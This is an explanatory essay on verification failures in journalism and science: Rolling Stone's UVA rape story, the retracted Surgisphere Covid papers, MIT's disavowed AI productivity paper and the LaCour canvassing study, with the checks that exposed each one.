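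On 10 December the Post published its interviews with the three friends who saw Jackie that night. Shapiro summarised them in WTOP's *UVA student's friends dispute Rolling Stone's account* (2014). The friends remembered Jackie crying and very upset, but disputed that she had visible blood or injuries. They said that they had urged her to go to the police, that she had refused, and that nobody had mentioned social status. Slate's *The Washington Post Inches Closer to Calling the UVA Gang Rape Story a Fabrication* (2014) read the Post as strongly implying that the gang rape might be invented.

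The Charlottesville police interviewed about 70 people over four months, without Jackie's cooperation. In March 2015 they announced that they had found "no substantive basis" for the account in the article.

This is good evidence that the article was wrong, but it doesn't show what happened to Jackie that night. The police chief, Timothy Longo, said something terrible might still have happened to her. Her phone records from 2012 might have helped, but the phone company no longer had them. Duffin and Stock say Jackie told them at the time that several men had forced her to perform oral sex. People at UVA who knew the case say she gave the university a similar account in 2013. This assault differs from the one Rolling Stone described, and it too depends on Jackie's word.

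It is also unclear whether Jackie knowingly lied. In a later lawsuit against Rolling Stone, the plaintiff's lawyers used email records to argue that she had created Haven Monahan herself, and the magazine's own lawyer told the jury that she had deceived the magazine on purpose. Jackie testified in 2016 that she had believed her account when she gave it. Either way, a fact-checker who called Duffin would have found the contradiction.

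### Correction, retraction and lawsuits

Dana wrote the first editor's note in a hurry on 5 December, as the Post was about to publish. The note said that the magazine's trust in Jackie "was misplaced" (Poynter, 2014). Critics accused the magazine of blaming the victim, according to iMediaEthics' *Rolling Stone UVA Rape Report out; 'A Story of Journalistic Failure'*. That evening Dana tweeted that the failure was the magazine's, not Jackie's, and a revised note the next day said the same.

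The revised note also said that Jackie's friends and student activists had strongly supported her account. Coronel and colleagues object that these people supported Jackie as a friend and fellow campaigner but could not confirm what she said. So even in its correction, Rolling Stone treated support from people who had heard Jackie's story as corroboration.

The magazine formally retracted the article and removed it from its website on 5 April 2015, when it published the Columbia report. In November 2016 a jury found Rolling Stone, its publisher and Erdely liable for defaming Nicole Eramo, the UVA dean who had handled Jackie's case, and awarded her $3 million. The two sides settled in April 2017. The magazine settled with Phi Kappa Psi for $1.65 million that June and with several of the fraternity's members in December. The jury was deciding whether the article had defamed Eramo, so its verdict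 does not establish what happened to Jackie either.

### Protecting a source and testing her account

Woods and Erdely concluded that their main mistake was being too accommodating to Jackie. There were serious reasons to be accommodating. Questioning a survivor's account can be traumatic, so counsellors advise reporters to let survivors keep some control over their stories. Trauma can also make memories patchy and contradictory. When Jackie disappeared for two weeks, Erdely reasonably thought that a traumatised person might behave this way. But if a truthful survivor and an unreliable source might both go silent or contradict themselves, a reporter can't learn much from either behaviour and needs evidence from someone else all the more.

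Coronel and colleagues reject the editors' explanation, because the magazine also skipped checks that Jackie had never objected to. Jackie was uncomfortable with Erdely contacting the lifeguard, but she never asked Erdely to stay away from the three friends. Calling them would not have exposed much about Jackie, since by her own account they already knew.

Feministing's *In wake of damning review of UVA rape article, Rolling Stone is still blaming Jackie* (2015) criticises the magazine for still blaming its source after the report. Kennedy (2015), in *At Rolling Stone, doubt preceded publication*, agrees that the missing interviews with the friends were the key failure, but gives more weight to the instinct to believe a victim, which he finds understandable.

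Jay Rosen, in PressThink's *Rolling Stone's A Rape on Campus* (2015), thinks the decisive mistake came at the beginning, when the magazine settled on a narrative and went looking for a case to fit it. Coronel and colleagues place it later, at the decision to go ahead without contacting the friends. They're probably right about which check would have stopped the article, but Rosen explains well why it needed stopping. Their report cites research finding that 2% to 8% of rape allegations are false, but that range may not apply to an allegation a reporter has picked for being unusually shocking. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are false, and that 20% of the false ones but only 2% of the true ones are dramatic enough for the reporter. The reporter then chooses from 10 false accounts and 19 true ones, so about a third are false. Nobody knows whether false accounts are more dramatic. But Erdely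 passed over other rape cases at UVA that had already gone through a formal process and chose one that hadn't.

Coronel and colleagues point to reporters who test an account without mistreating the person who gives it, by agreeing the terms in advance. Kristen Lombardi, who spent a year and a half investigating campus assault for the Center for Public Integrity, told women at the start that she would have to collect documents and talk to as many people involved as possible, including the accused. The women could choose when and where to talk, and how fast to go. Walt Bogdanich of the New York Times looks for hospital records, emergency calls and messages sent straight after the assault. Students can also sign waivers that let a reporter see their university files.

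The report also recommends that Rolling Stone ban pseudonyms or use them far more sparingly, and that it give people the specific allegations against them before publication. A fact-checker can know who a person is even when readers see only a pseudonym, but the magazine used "Drew" for a man it had never identified. Its senior editors still insisted that their system did not need to change. McPherson blamed decisions people had made because of the subject. She has a point, since the checker did ask the right question about Ryan, but the system also let Woods dismiss that question without Dana hearing about it.

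Lombardi was prepared to drop a story if the woman was not ready to have it checked. This protects both the woman and the people she accuses, but some true accounts will go unpublished because the person who could tell them can't face having a reporter call the accused.

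## A hospital database that no reviewer saw: Surgisphere, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine

In May 2020 two leading medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and The Lancet, each published a paper on Covid-19 that relied on a database belonging to Surgisphere, a small company in the Chicago area. The database supposedly held patient records that software had extracted from hospitals around the world. Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai, was an author of both papers.

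The NEJM paper came out on 1 May and used records from 169 hospitals on three continents, according to the journal's later notice, Rubin's *Expression of Concern* (2020). TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset* reports 8,910 patients. The authors found that people with heart disease were more likely to die of Covid-19, but that common heart drugs did not increase the risk.

The Lancet study, published on 22 May, was much larger and more alarming. In *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Of these, 14,888 had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, malaria drugs that President Trump and others were promoting as Covid treatments. The death rate was 9.3% among patients who took neither drug, 18.0% among those who took hydroxychloroquine alone, and 23.8% among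 those who took it with an antibiotic. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity, the authors estimated that hydroxychloroquine alone raised the risk of death at any given moment in hospital by about a third (hazard ratio 1.335, 95% confidence interval 1.223 to 1.457).

### Who had seen the records

The Lancet paper had four authors. Mandeep Mehra, a Harvard cardiologist, drafted it, and Desai acquired the data and did the statistical analysis. The one person the authors thanked for a statistical review also worked for Surgisphere.

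All of this appeared at the end of the paper, along with a statement that Mehra and another author, Amit Patel, had "full access to all the data in the study". But Marshall, in *Fixing chains of trust in health research*, writes that even the co-authors did not get the data, and the NEJM authors later admitted that they had lacked access to the raw records. The statement about access was itself evidence that the authors controlled, and the editors had no easy way to test it.

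Marshall describes publication as a chain of trust, in which readers trust the journal, the journal trusts its reviewers and the authors, and the authors trust each other. Two good reviewers can make up for a careless one, but the chain fails when only one author has handled the data and a problem in them doesn't show up in the manuscript. Here that author was Desai. As Hardwig would expect, the other authors lent the paper their reputations but added no evidence that the patients existed.

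### From the journal to the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) was running Solidarity, a trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to different Covid treatments. It had enrolled nearly 3,500 patients, and more than 400 hospitals were recruiting. On 23 May, the day after the Lancet paper appeared, the trial's leaders paused the hydroxychloroquine arm, according to Singh and Ravinetto (2020), in *COVID-19 therapeutics*. France, Italy and Australia also stopped new patients from joining trials of the drug or withdrew permission to prescribe it for Covid. The British regulator had recruitment suspended in COPCOV, a trial of hydroxychloroquine for preventing infection, as The Hospitalist (2021) reports.

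RECOVERY, a large British trial, handled the same news differently. The regulator wrote to the trial's investigators on 22 May. The independent monitoring committee then looked at deaths and side effects among RECOVERY's own patients and saw no reason to stop, and by 24 May the regulator had agreed that the trial could continue. The committee could decide without knowing whether Surgisphere's data were real because it had better data of its own.

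WHO's pause is easy to defend, since a short delay does much less harm than giving thousands of people a drug that kills them. Singh and Ravinetto still argue that trial leaders should have someone verify the source of observational data before they suspend recruitment, even when the journal is famous. That seems too demanding if verification takes weeks. RECOVERY's approach took about two days and would have worked just as well if the Lancet paper had been true.

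### What readers worked out without the data

On 28 May James Watson, a statistician at a tropical medicine unit in Thailand, and more than 100 other researchers published an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020). Watson had a motive to examine the paper closely because his unit was running COPCOV, but anyone could check most of the letter's objections.

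The clearest objection was that the paper included more Covid deaths from five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. The Guardian reported that the paper had 73 deaths by 21 April, while the official count was 67. Surgisphere replied that it had filed one Asian hospital under Australia by mistake. The Lancet published a corrected version on 29 May, which left 63 Australian patients, and said the conclusions had not changed.

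For the correction to be true, the misfiled hospital must have had 546 Covid inpatients by 14 April and described itself as Australasian. Peter Ellis takes up this point, made by the statistician Thomas Lumley, in *A peer-reviewed study that probably used fabricated data* (2020) on his statistics blog, freerangestats.info. Indonesia had enough patients in total, but probably not in one hospital, and an Indonesian hospital would be unlikely to call itself Australasian.

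The African figures were also hard to believe. If they were right, Surgisphere's hospitals had treated nearly 25% of the continent's Covid cases and recorded 40% of its deaths. The hospitals would also have needed electronic monitoring good enough to log an abnormal heart rhythm lasting six seconds.

Other figures were too similar to each other. Watson and colleagues noted that the patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes varied unusually little from one continent to another. The same is true of the paper's treatment groups:

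| | Neither drug | Chloroquine | Chloroquine and antibiotic | Hydroxychloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine and antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 81,144 | 1,868 | 3,783 | 3,016 | 6,221 |
| Mean age | 53.6 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| Diabetes | 13.6% | 13.8% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Low blood oxygen | 9.5% | 11.2% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| Died | 9.3% | 16.4% | 22.2% | 18.0% | 23.8% |

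The treated groups look barely sicker at the start than the untreated patients, although their death rate is about twice as high. One would expect a noticeable difference at the start, because doctors tend to try unproven drugs on the patients they are most worried about.

The authors also misdescribed their own table. They wrote that the groups had no significant differences in baseline characteristics, and they had defined significance in the usual way. But take the first and last columns, where the mean ages differ by 1.6 years. Individual ages have a standard deviation of about 17.6 years, so the standard error of that difference is

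17.6 × √(1/81,144 + 1/6,221) ≈ 0.23 years

The difference is therefore about seven standard errors, and two are normally enough for statistical significance. A reviewer could have found the discrepancy with a pocket calculator. It isn't a sign of fabrication, because honest authors write careless sentences too.

Ellis mostly investigated the company, not the patients. He found five Surgisphere employees on LinkedIn. Apart from Desai, they worked in sales, marketing, business development or editing. None appeared to be a software developer or a database engineer, and there was no legal team to handle contracts with 671 hospitals. The software that was supposed to collect the records had been on the market only since January 2019. Its website claimed a 2015 "Grand Prize" from the International Hospital Federation that had gone to a children's hospital in Texas.

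Ellis estimated that connecting such software to one hospital's records would cost at least $300,000, so 671 hospitals would have brought in about $200 million. The business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet estimated Surgisphere's revenue at $45,245, or $67 per hospital. Developers may not bother with LinkedIn, and estimates for small private companies can be badly wrong, but the revenue estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 4,000. Forbes had searched for Jukt Micronics in much the same way.

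The Australian hospitals that journalists then contacted knew nothing of Surgisphere, according to O'Mathúna (2022) in *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*. This was probably the strongest evidence, since a hospital that shares patient records with a foreign company ought to know about it.

Problems with the data were detectable even before the Lancet paper. In April, Desai and colleagues had posted a preprint (a manuscript that no journal has reviewed) that used the same database to argue that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin sharply reduced Covid deaths. According to O'Mathúna, Carlos Chaccour, a Venezuelan doctor who had worked in Africa, examined the preprint. It included three African patients on ventilators at a time when the continent had identified only two Covid patients, neither of them on a ventilator.

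### The audit and the retractions

Mehra had told people who asked for the data that agreements with governments and hospitals prevented the authors from sharing them. Both journals published expressions of concern on 2 June. Offord reports in *Concerns Build About Surgisphere Corporation's Dataset* that WHO announced the next day that it would resume testing hydroxychloroquine.

Meanwhile Desai's three co-authors on the Lancet paper had commissioned outside reviewers to audit Surgisphere, with his consent. The reviewers were to establish where the records came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere refused to send them the full dataset, its contracts with clients or the full report of an earlier audit, saying this would breach confidentiality, so the reviewers withdrew. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide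 for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

The contracts were the most important thing the reviewers asked for, because a contract would have given them the name of a hospital they could phone. Even if they had analysed the full dataset for weeks, they could have learned only that Surgisphere's numbers were consistent with one another.

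Confidentiality was a poor reason to refuse. Hospitals do have to protect their patients, and some might not want the public to know that they had sold access to records, but a private audit would have revealed nothing to the public. *Open science saves lives* (Besançon, Peiffer-Smadja and colleagues, 2021) points to OpenSAFELY, a project that made medical data available to researchers during the pandemic while complying with privacy law.

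NEJM published its retraction on 4 June. The Lancet announced its own the same day, as Axios' *Medical journal retracts study that fueled hydroxychloroquine concerns* (2020) reported, but its notice is dated 5 June. Two weeks is very fast for a medical retraction.

Desai signed the retraction notice in NEJM but not the one in The Lancet. In the NEJM notice, *Retraction*, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) state that "all the authors were not granted access to the raw data". MyJoyOnline observes that this seems to mean Desai could not see his own company's data. Presumably the authors meant that some of them couldn't.

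In both notices, the authors said that they could not confirm the data, but they did not call it invented. Ellis thought fabrication was by far the most likely explanation, and the evidence he and others collected makes it hard to think of a better one. But without the database or the contracts, nobody outside the company could establish how much of the data was real.

On 16 September France's health authority was still citing the retracted paper among its reasons for withdrawing its advice on emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, and it did not mention the retraction, according to Science's *COVID-19 data scandal prompts tweaks to elite journal's review process* (2020). By then large trials had found no benefit from the drug, but they had not reproduced the increase in deaths that Mehra and colleagues reported.

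### Is it a reviewer's job to catch fraud?

Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, told the New York Times that the paper was a fabrication and "a monumental fraud". But he said peer review was never meant to detect outright deceit, and that people who expected it to had "a fundamental misunderstanding of what peer review is". He and Eric Rubin, the editor of NEJM, agreed the papers should never have appeared. They also pointed out that Mehra had signed statements saying he had access to all the data.

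Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, thought Horton was using the fraud as an excuse. On his blog he argued that the Lancet paper would have been bad even if every patient had been real, because it adjusted for how ill people were with only two yes-or-no measures, which is far too crude when doctors choose who gets the drug. Watson had raised this objection early on, and it doesn't depend on suspecting anyone. Gelman also objected that The Lancet had at first defended the paper as if a confidential review by three or four people counted for more than open criticism from everyone else.

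Journals encourage readers to treat peer review as a mark of reliability. When the Lancet editors announced reforms that September, they described their journals as "trusted sources of information", as AFP's *Lancet boosts review process after COVID study retraction* (2020) reports. A journal can reasonably say that its reviewers don't check whether the patients exist, but this is harder to justify if it says so only after a scandal, when governments have already acted on the paper.

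Horton is right that reviewers could not have proved fraud from the manuscript, but they only had to ask which hospitals had supplied the data, and the manuscript gave them several reasons to ask. Marshall notes that the contributors' section alone showed that everything depended on one author. Mario Malički, who co-edits a journal on research integrity, asks in Offord's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal* how the editors and reviewers, including a statistical reviewer, missed what the research community saw once the paper came out. The Lancet keeps its reviews confidential, and Watson and colleagues' request to publish them was sensible.

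Some of the answer is that there were far more readers than reviewers. Suppose that each person who studies the paper has a 1% chance of knowing something that exposes it, such as the number of Covid deaths in Australia. Four reviewers have about a 4% chance of catching the problem between them, while a thousand readers are almost certain to. (The readers' chances needn't be fully independent for this to work, as long as they know different things.)

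Gelman concludes that open criticism after publication is better than secret review before it. It worked better here, but it depends on many people scrutinising a paper. The NEJM paper used the same database and had been out since 1 May, yet the journal issued its expression of concern only after readers had found serious problems in the Lancet paper. Perhaps fewer people wanted to challenge a reassuring result about heart drugs. Readers also start checking a paper only after it has begun to do harm, and WHO acted on the Lancet paper within a day.

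### Would the Lancet's new rules have stopped the papers?

The Editors of the Lancet Group (2020) announced changes to their procedures in *Learning from a retraction* on 17 September. The Hospitalist describes the changes in detail.

The most useful new rule requires more than one author to declare that they have directly accessed and verified the data. When academics work with a company, at least one of them must be an academic. If both journals had had this rule at the time and Mehra had taken it seriously, it would have stopped both papers. He would have had to ask Surgisphere for the records, and Surgisphere would probably have refused him, as it later refused the auditors.

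But the Lancet paper already carried a statement that Mehra and Patel had full access. Authors who sign one inaccurate declaration may sign another, and Malički says journals lack the resources to check. The new wording should still help with authors who are careless rather than dishonest, because it is easier to persuade yourself that you have "access" to data than that you have verified it. It is less clear what counts as verifying. An academic who opened a spreadsheet from Surgisphere would satisfy the rule without learning whether any hospital had contributed to it. However, a complete spreadsheet is harder to fake than a summary table, and another journal has since exposed false trials by demanding raw data.

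For papers that use large sets of patient records, editors must also find at least one reviewer who knows the dataset in detail. This rule would have blocked both papers if editors had applied it strictly, because nobody outside Surgisphere knew the database. But an editor in a hurry might have settled for an expert on hospital records in general. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who studies such data, doubts that the rule is realistic, because private companies often keep their sources confidential and no outside authority audits them.

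Krumholz also shows why it is risky to judge claims by how plausible they sound. Komodo, an established health-data company, advertised records on 325 million patients when the United States had a population of about 328 million. That sounds at least as implausible as Surgisphere's 671 hospitals, but Komodo stood by the number when asked.

Very large datasets now need a review by a data science expert as well as a statistical review. This might well have worked, because a data scientist would be more likely than a cardiologist to wonder, as Ellis did, how a handful of salespeople had connected hundreds of hospitals' computer systems. It would have helped less with the NEJM paper, since a dataset of 8,910 patients might not count as very large.

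The editors will also ask every reviewer whether they have concerns about research integrity. This takes almost no effort and may help a reviewer who has a vague suspicion but thinks it would be rude to mention it, though it can't help one who hasn't noticed anything. The new data-sharing requirements would also have had little effect, because the authors already had an explanation for why they couldn't share the data.

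None of these rules requires anyone to contact a hospital. An editor could ask the company for its list of hospitals in confidence, pick five at random and call each one through its public switchboard. If half the hospitals on the list had never supplied any data, the chance that all five would confirm they had is about 3% (0.5⁵). Krumholz is right that no journal can audit a private database, but an editor could make these calls in an afternoon. The check would be harder with a company that buys its records from insurers and other middlemen, because hospitals whose data it really held might never have heard of it.

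## Data from an unnamed company: the MIT paper on AI and scientific discovery

Surgisphere did not name its hospitals, but its own identity was public. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about a company he did not name. MIT disavowed the paper six months later.

Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that a large American firm had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who developed new materials. The scientists entered the properties they wanted, such as how much a material should bend light, and the tool proposed chemical structures that should have them. According to the paper, the firm introduced the tool in three waves about six months apart, starting in May 2022, and chose at random which teams got it first. Random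 assignment makes such a study persuasive because the teams with the tool should otherwise resemble the teams still waiting for it.

According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the number of product prototypes rose by 17%. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and 82% of those surveyed reportedly said they enjoyed their work less.

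Toner-Rodgers appeared to have a great deal of data, all of which reached readers through him. He described laboratory test results, patent filings, prototypes, more than 1.6 million entries from the scientists' work logs and a survey with 447 replies.

### What an audience of economists could check

Dugan and Lahart reconstructed the affair in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, published in the Wall Street Journal in November 2025. Near the end of his first semester, in 2023, Toner-Rodgers told friends that an old classmate worked at a big materials company and might get him data from an AI experiment. He took the idea to David Autor, a leading labour economist at MIT. In June 2024 he presented early results at a lunchtime seminar to about two dozen people, including Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize that year. By November he was presenting the paper at the National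 Bureau of Economic Research, where it was well received, and a witness had cited it in testimony to Congress.

Economists at a seminar are good at asking whether an author's conclusions follow from the data. They ask whether the assignment was really random and whether the result holds under a different statistical method. Toner-Rodgers had prepared for such questions, writing that he had tried several other estimators and got nearly the same answers. But to find out whether the experiment took place, the audience would have had to ask the company, and they didn't know which company it was.

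Firms often let economists use their records only on condition of anonymity, so withholding the company's name was not suspicious in itself. But someone at MIT could have asked Toner-Rodgers for the name in confidence, as the journals could have asked for the names of Surgisphere's hospitals, and then asked the company's lawyers whether they knew about the study. MIT, Autor and Acemoglu won't discuss the investigation, citing privacy rules, so outsiders can't tell what anyone asked him for before he released the paper.

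Only plausibility was left to judge the paper by, and economists found it very plausible. Autor hoped that AI would narrow the gap between workers, and Acemoglu doubted that it would raise productivity much. The results contradicted both of them, which Dugan and Lahart observe resembled the messiness of real life. In The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, however, a blogger trained in materials science objected that almost every outcome moved in a clear direction with high statistical significance, which rarely happens in a real trial this complicated. The conclusions were awkward for existing theories and the data behind them were very tidy, and someone inventing a study can arrange both.

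The size of the main effect didn't help in judging whether the result was real either. A commenter on *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, a forum post by a physicist who models materials on computers, thought the effect was roughly what companies in the field had claimed for a decade. Anyone making up a result can read those claims and pick a number that matches.

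One table in the paper did contain a mistake that any reader could have found. Toner-Rodgers included it to show that random assignment had produced three similar groups. In the third wave 20% of the scientists worked on metals and alloys, against 34% in each of the other two. He expressed each gap as a normalised difference, which is the gap divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups, and for metals he reported 0.04. But whether a scientist works on metals is a yes-or-no variable, and the standard deviation of such a variable can't be more than about 0.5. The normalised difference must therefore be at least

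(0.34 − 0.20) / 0.5 = 0.28

or seven times what he reported. The entry for polymers is wrong in the same way. An honest author with a bug in his code could have printed this table, and a gap of 14 percentage points could easily arise by chance when the third wave has only 41 teams. So the mistake isn't evidence of fraud, but it would have been a good reason to ask for the data.

### Elkan's email and Corning's complaint

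Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. When he read the paper around the end of 2024, he thought the tool sounded too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep quiet about such a success. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Autor and Acemoglu with questions about the paper's "academic integrity", and they began to investigate.

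Elkan had no more access to the data than the seminar audience did. His plausibility check worked because he knew the technology and the industry, and noticed how few companies fitted the description. The BS Detector later drew up a slightly longer list of 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, but thought none of them fitted well, especially since about a third of the scientists in the paper worked on metals. A checker can contact every company on a list this short. Some would refuse to answer, and a firm protecting a trade secret might deny everything, but denials from all four would still be useful evidence.

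The warning signs are easy to overrate in hindsight. The BS Detector's author wrote his post on the day MIT disowned the paper, and admits that he had previously read only the press coverage. The physicist who wrote the forum post had looked at the paper and noticed that its materials science was thin, but still took its findings at face value. Robert Palgrave, a critic of earlier claims about AI and new materials, was sceptical when the paper came out, but mostly because it is hard to define how novel a material is, an objection that could also be made to an honest paper.

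On 31 January, less than four weeks after Elkan's email, Corning filed a complaint about the domain name corningresearch.com with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that settles such disputes. WIPO found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the name. He never responded, and Corning won its transfer.

Whoever controls a domain like that can send email that seems to come from Corning. The BS Detector guesses that Toner-Rodgers used it to send himself fake emails, or to host documents he could show to an adviser. That would explain the registration, but nobody has published an email or document from the site. If the guess is right, he was forging evidence of where the data came from, as Stephen Glass did with his website for Jukt Micronics. A checker could detect such a forgery by calling Corning's switchboard.

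In May 2025 he admitted in a WhatsApp message to other students that he had forged one such document, a data-use agreement, which is the contract that lets a researcher use a company's records. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty on my part". A forged agreement is hard to spot because companies word them differently, and few professors would know what a particular company's version should look like. A university could make the forgery much harder by insisting on signing the agreement itself, since its lawyers would then have to deal with the company's.

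### How much of the study was false

Investigators may have proved that the study was invented, but they have not done so in public. MIT's verdict, the forged contract and the bloggers' suspicions are separate matters, and the table shows who has said what.

| Who | What they say about the data | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | It has no confidence in where the data came from or whether they are valid | A confidential review, with the evidence unpublished |
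| Corning and 3M | They did not run the experiment or share data with Toner-Rodgers | Their own statements to the Wall Street Journal |
| Toner-Rodgers | The data were real, but he forged the permission to use them after the company wanted to pull out | His message to other students |
| The BS Detector | He most likely made up all of it | The text of the paper and knowledge of the field |

MIT's finding deserves the most weight because its committee could question Toner-Rodgers and demand his files, although student privacy law stops it from publishing what it learned. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It also referred to misconduct, but did not say that the experiment never happened.

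The denials from Corning and 3M are independent of Toner-Rodgers, but they cover only those two companies. He said the firm had wanted to withdraw, so it might now prefer to deny involvement. Corning's denial matters more than 3M's because the domain name suggests he wanted people to think the firm was Corning.

Toner-Rodgers admits the forgery but denies the larger offence. His account doesn't fit MIT's finding very well, because a missing permission would make the data improper to use, but not unreliable or invalid. He could also settle the matter by showing the records to someone trustworthy, and he didn't return the Journal's calls.

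Dugan and Lahart found another reason for doubt in two earlier drafts. In the April 2024 draft, the scientists belonged to 421 teams and more than three-quarters of idea generation came from AI. In the September draft, the figures were 221 teams and 57%. An adviser comparing the drafts should have asked why the figures had changed, though the reasons might have been innocent. The team counts differ by a single digit, so one could be a typing error. Toner-Rodgers also wrote that he had sorted the scientists' tasks with Claude 3.5, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2024, so the April percentage must have come from some other method. Autor wouldn't say whether he had seen the April draft, but he called the questions legitimate.

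This evidence makes it likely that Toner-Rodgers invented the whole study, and it looked that way to Dugan and Lahart too. If the study were real, a company would have to have run a huge trial, given the results to a first-year student, tried to take them back and kept quiet ever since. But in his message to the other students, Toner-Rodgers admitted only to forging the agreement.

### Why MIT could not withdraw the paper

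Autor and Acemoglu took the case to MIT's committee on discipline in February 2025, but the university said nothing in public until 16 May. Toner-Rodgers kept promoting the paper and presented it at a Materials Research Society workshop in March. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, an online list of cases, the Congressional Research Service cited the paper in a publication dated 27 March, and the European Central Bank cited it in one dated 1 April. MIT was already investigating when both appeared.

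Confidentiality protects a student whose accuser turns out to be wrong, and three months isn't slow for a university inquiry. But people relying on the paper during those months had no way to know that its two most famous supporters no longer trusted it.

In May, Acemoglu and Autor said publicly that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT wrote to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper, and to arXiv, an online repository where he had posted it without peer review. MIT understood that only a paper's authors could ask arXiv to withdraw it, and it had told Toner-Rodgers to do so, but he hadn't. So MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, and suggested that leaving it up might break arXiv's code of conduct.

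Some people reported this as a retraction, as the physicist did in the title of his forum post. The first commenter objected that MIT had only asked for a withdrawal and that arXiv had apparently not yet acted. No journal had published the paper, so none could retract it. The full text from December 2024 is still available because arXiv keeps earlier versions of a paper readable after marking the latest one as withdrawn.

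A co-author could have made the request that Toner-Rodgers refused to make, as one had done ten years earlier for a paper in Science.

### LaCour and Green: a dataset anyone could download

In December 2014, Science published a study by Donald Green, a professor at Columbia University, and Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles. They reported that a doorstep conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters warmer towards gay people, and that the effect lasted more than a year. The data supposedly came from repeated online surveys of 11,948 voters in Los Angeles County, and LaCour posted the data for other researchers to download.

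Green had seen only the files that LaCour posted publicly. In a 2015 statement, quoted again in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025), he explained that he had limited his analysis to those files because he lacked ethics approval for the study at Columbia. Like the Surgisphere papers' co-authors, he vouched for records he had never examined. He called his failure to verify the original survey data "a serious mistake".

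David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. Their trial run in May 2015 got far fewer replies than LaCour had reported. On 15 May they phoned the survey firm they believed had done the original work to ask about its methods. The firm had never heard of the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and said it couldn't have done much of what the paper described. They could get this independent evidence only because they had a firm to contact.

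They then went back to the posted data with Peter Aronow, a Yale statistician. Their paper, *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), listed eight problems. Two of its tests show particularly well what a dataset can reveal.

#### The match with a national survey

The voters in LaCour's study rated their feelings towards gay men and lesbians from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer". The first round of ratings looked like real human answers, with many at exactly 50, so Broockman and colleagues suspected that LaCour had taken them from a real survey. They thought of the Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP), a 2012 national survey, because LaCour had used its wording and had access to its data. CCAP's data weren't generally public, but Kalla found a copy that another researcher had posted with an unrelated paper.

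To compare the two sets of ratings they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every score x, one works out the share of people in each survey who answered x or less, written F(x) for one survey and G(x) for the other. The test statistic is the largest gap between those shares:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

For LaCour's voters and the CCAP respondents, D was 0.0087, so the two shares differed by less than one percentage point at every score. Two random samples from the same population would show a D at least that large about 48% of the time.

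Small samples can hide a difference, but here the same test easily distinguished LaCour's data from the other datasets that Broockman and colleagues tried. D was 0.06 when they compared his data with only the Californians in CCAP, and a gap that large would arise by chance about twice in ten billion tries. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 for surveys from Miami, Philadelphia and earlier national studies. LaCour's voters were supposed to be people in one Californian county who had recruited their friends and neighbours. It would be very strange for them to resemble the whole country so much more closely than California.

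The match depends on how Broockman and colleagues treated people in CCAP who had skipped the question. They counted them as 50, which is a common convention. LaCour's file had no skipped answers.

#### Changes that looked like random noise

People answer feeling thermometers inconsistently. Someone who picks 60 in June may pick 75 in July for no particular reason, and a few people will swing from one end of the scale to the other. Broockman and colleagues looked at voters in LaCour's second experiment who were not assigned a visit from a canvasser. These voters' later ratings barely moved, and the changes followed a normal distribution. None of the 3,160 later answers strayed markedly from that pattern.

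The simplest explanation was that someone had taken each voter's first rating and added a random number:

later rating = first rating + normal noise, cut off at 0 and 100

This explains several oddities in the file. In the first round 231 of 1,203 voters answered exactly 50, but in the second only 34 of 1,039 did. Real people would keep choosing 50, because it's a natural answer for someone without strong feelings, but adding a random number changes nearly all of those answers. Answers of exactly 0 rose from one in the first round to 38 in the second, which happens if the noise pushes low ratings below zero and the forger rounds them back up.

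The correlations are even more telling. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. If two later rounds are each the first round plus their own separate noise, then the correlation between them should be about the product of their correlations with the first round. In LaCour's file the second round had a correlation of 0.972 with the first, and the third round had one of 0.959. The product is

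0.972 × 0.959 ≈ 0.932

and the actual correlation between the second and third rounds was 0.931. Among real voters it should be higher. Some people change their minds and stay changed, so their second and third answers resemble each other more than either resembles the first.

Broockman and colleagues then made their own version of the data by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 to the CCAP ratings and cutting off the results at 0 and 100. The test did not distinguish the resulting data from LaCour's third round.

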